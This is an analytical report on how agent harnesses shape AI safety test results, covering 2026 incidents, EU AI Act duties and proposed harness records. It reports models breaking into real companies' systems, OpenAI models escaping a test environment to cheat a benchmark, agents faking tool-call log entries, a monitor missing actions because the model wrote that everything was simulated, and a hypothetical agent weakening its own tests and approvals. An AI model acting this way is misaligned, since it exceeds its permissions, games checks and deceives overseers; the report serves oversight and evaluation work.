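Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, also during tests that Irregular ran. The fictional target again had a real company's name, and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular blamed human error for the overlap. Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and denied that it was misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, said "the model acted appropriately" because it stopped after identifying the company as real.

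That resembles Anthropic's first verdict, and stopping does count in Gemini's favour. But the research model also stopped, and replays showed that it rarely did. Three stops in three runs are better evidence than one stop, but if the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a true stopping rate as low as 37%. Outsiders would also need the transcripts to judge whether Gemini should have recognised the companies sooner. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check at least one of its judgements.

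Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave Meta's model internet access. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta added that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service and that the company was investigating. Meta would not disclose more about what the model did, according to the American public radio station WUWM (2026). The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach the service, but not what the model had seen by then or whether another model would have stopped.

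The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents were one problem in the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. The shared supplier is good evidence for a common trigger, but this does not rule out faults in the models, because Anthropic's replays show that models given the same false setting behaved differently.

Two other incidents that summer did not begin with an accidental connection. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access. So Mythos 5 also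 misbehaved without Irregular's misconfiguration. The September assessment left that case for later.

### How harnesses change safety scores

Incidents like these are rare and involve one harness at a time. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with 60,112 scored answers. Each of six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the plan before running the main study.

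The first harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second has several instances of the model work on one answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, gives each to a separate model call and combines the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

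Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up. The separate calls then answered open questions, and a final call that saw the options turned those answers into a choice. Gringras also ran an experiment that asked identical questions with and without options. Without them, models scored 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy benchmark. The missing options can't be the whole reason for the drop, since removing them should have raised scores on these two benchmarks. The drop may come from turning open answers back into a choice.

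A harness that passed the whole question to every call made almost no difference. On the multiple-choice versions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without that harness. On the open versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. An evaluator could have found the fault in map-reduce by reading the text that each call received.

The averages hide a strong interaction between model and harness. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to a gain of only 1 point.

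Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in outcomes to the harness and 15.1% to the benchmark. As in the large coding grid, these are shares of the variation between single answers, so a small share is compatible with a 7-point drop. The estimated reliability of one combined safety score was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to tell whether such a score is useless or very good.

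Scoring could also distort the findings. Gringras found that a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory results. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also built most of the test software, though the map-reduce result holds when Opus 4.6 is excluded.

All four benchmarks grade answers to short questions, while the models in Anthropic's incidents acted for 10 to 34 hours. Harnesses may matter more for actions than for answers. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues that used 750 tasks for agents that act in physical surroundings, and in it the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

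### Broken harnesses and elicitation

A harness can also make a model look safer than it is. Developers test for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a fault in the harness ends the runs early, the model fails the test and appears harmless.

The security firm Lasso had Kimi K2.6 play an attacker against simulated applications in two harnesses. The model averaged 14.3 turns and succeeded 22 times in one harness, but averaged 1.0 turn and succeeded once in the other, which had to translate its messages (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*). Claude Sonnet 5, which needed no translation, succeeded about equally often in both (Underhill, 2026, *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*).

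An evaluator who looked only at successes might have concluded that Kimi was a poor attacker. Checking the number of turns would have revealed the fault. Giving the agent a harmless task of similar length in the same harness is also a useful check. If it fails that task too, its failure at the dangerous one is not evidence of safety.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic brings in outside partners to test its models in a wider range of environments than it could build alone. It ran its cybersecurity tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its released models, to measure what the underlying model could do. It kept the models' safety training in place, though it sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it. Safety training affects the measurement because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it.

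The choice of harness matters just as much. A generic harness can hide much of a model's coding skill, as it did with GPT-5, and could hide a dangerous skill in the same way. Evaluators should test the model in at least its native harness and a good generic one, allow plenty of time and tokens, and use the highest score that holds up when the test is repeated. That score is only a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may build a better harness after release.

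Testing conduct requires a different kind of elicitation, so Anthropic's auditor actively tries to provoke harmful actions. Anthropic warns that the results depend on how its engineers built the auditor. The internal version has more complex functions than the public one, Petri, so an outsider who runs Petri is using a different harness and may get different rates. The models' ranking can also change between scenarios. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across the simulations, but in the simulation that tested whether models would try to leave a restricted environment, Anthropic's chart has Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%.

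### From a pairing to a model

Let *r*(*m*, *h*) be how often model *m* does something harmful in harness *h* on a given set of tasks. A test in one harness can show that this rate is below some limit *L*. To call the model itself safe on those tasks, an evaluator has to show that

max over *h* in *H* of *r*(*m*, *h*) < *L*

where *H* contains every harness in which people are likely to use the model. One bad harness is enough to refute the claim, and one good harness can't establish it. Running several harnesses helps, especially if they differ in ways that matter for safety, such as whether the agent can give up and whether anything blocks its actions. The evaluator should report the worst result along with the average. Each harness also needs enough runs, because even 100 runs without a harmful action are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

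The harness people use may be much safer than the one in the test. Anthropic checked what Claude Code's auto mode, a filter that reviews actions before the harness carries them out, would have done in the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, probably because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Anthropic expects that the filter would have prevented harm in two of the three cases. The same weights would have produced a safer agent with the filter, but customers who used them in a harness without it would not have had that protection.

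Such protection can also depend on the model. Another of Anthropic's monitors reads the records afterwards, including the model's reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a monitor tested with one model will work equally well with the next.

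Since nobody can test every harness, a claim about the model may instead need a worst-case argument. One such argument is that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm, even after strong elicitation. Another is that containment keeps the agent from reaching anyone, however it behaves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the practice machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed, so an evaluator who relies on containment still has to find out whether the model is skilled enough to break out.

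## European law and proposed records of the harness

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on the company that supplies a model and others on the company that supplies a finished system. An investigator would need a common record of the harness, the software around the model, to tell what the model and the harness each contributed, but the Act does not prescribe one. Researchers proposed two formats for such a record in 2026.

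### Models and systems in the AI Act

*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the EU AI Act's definitions, as amended in 2026. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. Codex is a system under these definitions, and the model inside it is a general-purpose model.

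Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components to become systems. Its only example of a component is a user interface, but the system prompt, the tools and the loop would presumably count too. The inference engine is harder to classify, because the recital treats API access as one way of putting a model on the market, and an API customer gets the engine and the model as one product.

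### Who owes which duties

| Who | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities and inform companies that build on it | Since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of such a model with systemic risk | Also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents | The same |
| Provider of a system that talks to people or generates content | Make clear that AI is involved | Since 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to mark their output |
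| Provider of a high-risk system | Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions and oversee the system | The same as for its provider |

The law firm Kennedys summarises the duties in the first row, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives their dates. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the duties on models therefore apply, but most of the duties on agents do not.

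A company that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own. Anthropic therefore has the duties of both a model provider and a downstream provider for Claude Code. Under the amended Act, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system whose maker also made the model, with exceptions such as regulated products and law enforcement. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. If one company makes the model and another the harness, a national authority will usually supervise the system while the Commission supervises the model. Each may then have records of only the model or only the harness.

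A customer that retrains a model may become the provider of a new one. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the rough threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original training. A customer that does not change the weights can still become the provider of a high-risk system, either by putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use or by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk one. A substantial modification is a change that the first provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Whether adding a tool counts may therefore depend on what the first provider wrote down in advance.

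Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments add fines for suppliers that don't. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, so the exemption covers the maker of an open-source harness but not the maker of an open-weight model. This does limited harm to attribution because anyone can read the harness's code, though an investigator would still need the settings the customer used.

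### Testing a model's duties through a harness

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm such as help with building biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This classification can also depend on a harness. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, and nobody can observe a model using tools without a harness to run them.

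Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". However, signatories should still consider the system as far as they can reasonably foresee it, including its architecture, the other software that may surround the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

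An appendix applies this to model evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, so that the test doesn't understate what the model can do. The elicitation must also match what potential misusers can do and the context in which people will use the model. Examples include adapting the scaffolding, tools, prompts and amount of computation.

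The duty thus falls on the model's provider, but the evidence comes from tests of agents. An authority reading a test result has to ask which harness produced it, because the harness can greatly change the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a preliminary result that OpenAI published after its models broke into outside systems. In a new test, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with a production harness and system prompt. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from one evaluation.

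That result also shows how the Code's two conditions can conflict. The production harness is closer to expected use, while someone trying to misuse the model would choose a harness with fewer safeguards. A provider that tests only one harness meets only one condition, so it should test both and report the results separately.

### An invented case: the deleted orders

Suppose a web shop wants to delete the test orders its staff created during the year. It uses an agent that a software firm sells under its own name, with a model that the firm rents from a developer. The shop has added its own tool, `remove_test_orders`, which handles one month at a time. According to its description, the tool deletes only test orders, but a bug makes it delete every order without an invoice number, including real ones.

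The harness asks for approval before the first deletion, and an employee clicks "always allow". The tool deletes January's orders and returns a list of them with customers' names and payments. The model then calls the tool for the other eleven months, and the shop loses 4,000 real orders.

Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the shop is the deployer. Tidying up orders is not a high-risk use, so the firm doesn't have to keep technical documentation or build in a log. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer has to report serious incidents, but the closest part of the definition is "serious harm to property", and it is unclear whether lost order data qualifies.

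The answer changes if the shop uses the same agent to rank job applicants and the agent deletes their applications. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the law will require someone to provide documentation and logs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, draft Commission guidance says providers of agentic platforms must either consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts or accept the high-risk duties.

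If the software firm did exclude them, the shop becomes the provider and has to document a harness it did not write. A first provider normally has to help the new one with documentation and technical access, but not if the first provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. The shop might still be able to rely on the separate rule about written agreements with suppliers, but the amendments do not explain how the two rules fit together.

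The Act also doesn't determine who pays for the lost orders. Its fines punish breaches of duty but don't compensate the shop. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, but it protects people rather than companies and excludes data used for professional purposes. The shop would therefore have to rely on its contracts and on national law. A court might have to weigh the bug in the shop's tool, an approval button with no limit on what it approved, and a model that continued after receiving the names of real customers.

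### Two formats for a record

Signatories to the Code accept that they can't wait until after a serious incident to gather the information needed to reconstruct it, because that information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by then. Under the two formats, companies would save much of it in advance.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Harness Card, a form that developers would submit with every agent benchmark score. It has seven headings, called layers. In October, Gertler and colleagues published a portable specification with eight components, plus fields for the model and for changes. They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, cost or how easily someone can audit the agent.

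This table fills in the specification for the web shop, with invented entries, and gives the closest layer of the Harness Card.

| Field in the specification | Harness Card layer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and release | None | Shop Assistant 4.2 |
| Model pairing | None | Model M, version 3.1 |
| Orchestration and planning | Scheduling | One agent; stops when the model makes no tool call, or after 60 calls |
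| Context and memory | Context | Summarises older steps after 100,000 tokens |
| Tool and action interfaces | Tool | Search and read (software firm); `remove_test_orders`, version 1 (shop) |
| Operational knowledge | None | Firm's system prompt, then the shop's instruction file |
| Sandboxing | Execution | Order database only; no internet |
| Permission model | Governance | Reading is automatic; deleting needs approval |
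| Verification, evaluation and observability | Verification and Observability | Logs every call; does not check what a deletion removed |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Execution and Scheduling | 20-minute limit; no backup before deletions |
| Declared changeable parts | None | Employees may change permissions; the agent may not |
| Run-start configuration | None | As above, saved at 14:00 |
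| Material changes | None | 14:02: deletion by this tool switched from "ask" to "automatic" by an employee; never reversed |
| Run-end state | None | 14:09: permission still "automatic"; twelve deletions; agent reported success |

The 14:02 entry is the most useful one. From the release settings alone, a reader would think a person had approved every deletion, but eleven of the twelve went ahead without anyone being asked. The record also shows that the sandbox held, since the agent touched nothing outside the order database. Gertler and colleagues separate sandboxing from permissions because an agent can do unauthorised damage inside an intact sandbox.

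None of the Harness Card's listed fields covers the system prompt, which is a more serious gap than the lack of a change log. A completed card could have omitted both the old instructions behind Grok's posts in July 2025 and the line that told Claude Code to write less. The specification does cover where instructions come from and the order in which the harness loads them. Neither format has a field for the company that hosts the model. Anyone who adopts either format should add one, because a host can change an agent's results without any change to the harness or the published weights.

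Other researchers divide the harness differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds seven subsystems common to all of them. Gertler and colleagues would revise their list if independent researchers could not apply it consistently, but they do not report testing this. Their evidence also comes mainly from coding agents.

### Harnesses that change during a run

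The Harness Card describes the configuration behind a benchmark score. That is enough if the configuration stays the same, but some agents now edit their own tools and settings. The specification therefore separates the release from the run. It records what the developer shipped, what may change, the settings at the start, any material changes, and the settings and outcome at the end. A change is material if it affects one of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. Each entry gives the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, and how long it lasted.

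Such a log can show a pattern that no single entry would. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look harmless on its own, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker checks.

An agent that can turn off an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore propose keeping the log where the agent can't write to it and regularly comparing it with settings that someone else has observed. Even a protected log can contain a false entry if the command it received differs from the one that ran. As an example, they cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, in which agents shared techniques for faking tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated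 contained faked entries, all small in scale. METR found no case of an agent successfully altering earlier entries.

Existing products don't yet keep such a log. Gertler and colleagues filled in their form for Claude Code from its public documentation and found that it produces none of the three run-level records as such, although an investigator could partly reconstruct the changes from its session logs. The AI Act alone won't solve this, because it sets no common format for the harness, although it will require high-risk systems to have automatic logs and documentation of how their components fit together and of planned changes. Gertler and colleagues expect more from leaderboards that require a record with each entry, and from large customers that refuse to buy without one.

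### Trade secrets, cost and missing comparisons

Companies may object that a full record would give their harness design to competitors. The specification lets them keep source code and prompts private and instead publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. An authorised auditor can then check that the company has produced the right file. As a precedent, the European Commission (2025) points out in the Code's transparency chapter that recipients of model documentation must protect trade secrets. Publishing hashes works for regulators and courts but does little for outside researchers, who could see that a prompt had changed without being able to rerun the old one.

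The cost of keeping the records is harder to judge, because neither proposal measures it. Software could generate most of the form from an agent's configuration, which should be cheap and would keep the form up to date. Storing every version of every tool and prompt would cost more. The amended Act lets smaller companies file simplified documentation for high-risk systems, and a harness record could also have a short version, as long as that version kept the log of changes.

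The most important objection to disclosure is that it doesn't establish causes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the minimal and full harnesses differ in six of the seven layers, all but execution, so a reader could not tell from the two cards which layer raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in hoping that a reader who compares two cards could tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model, the harness or their interaction. They also acknowledge that disclosure doesn't stop a developer from trying many harnesses and submitting the one that scores best.

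They therefore pair the card with an experiment that runs at least two models in at least two harnesses on the same tasks. Their full grid of three models and three harnesses cost only $216 and would have taken about 84 hours if run sequentially, though web-browsing benchmarks can cost far more.

For the web shop, an investigator could use the saved record to restart the agent just after the first deletion, once with the same model and once with another. If the other model stopped on seeing the customers' names and the original did not, the original model's conduct would help explain the loss. If both carried on, the investigator could try turning the approval back on and correcting the tool's description to see which change prevented the loss. The investigator would need the record to set up these runs faithfully.
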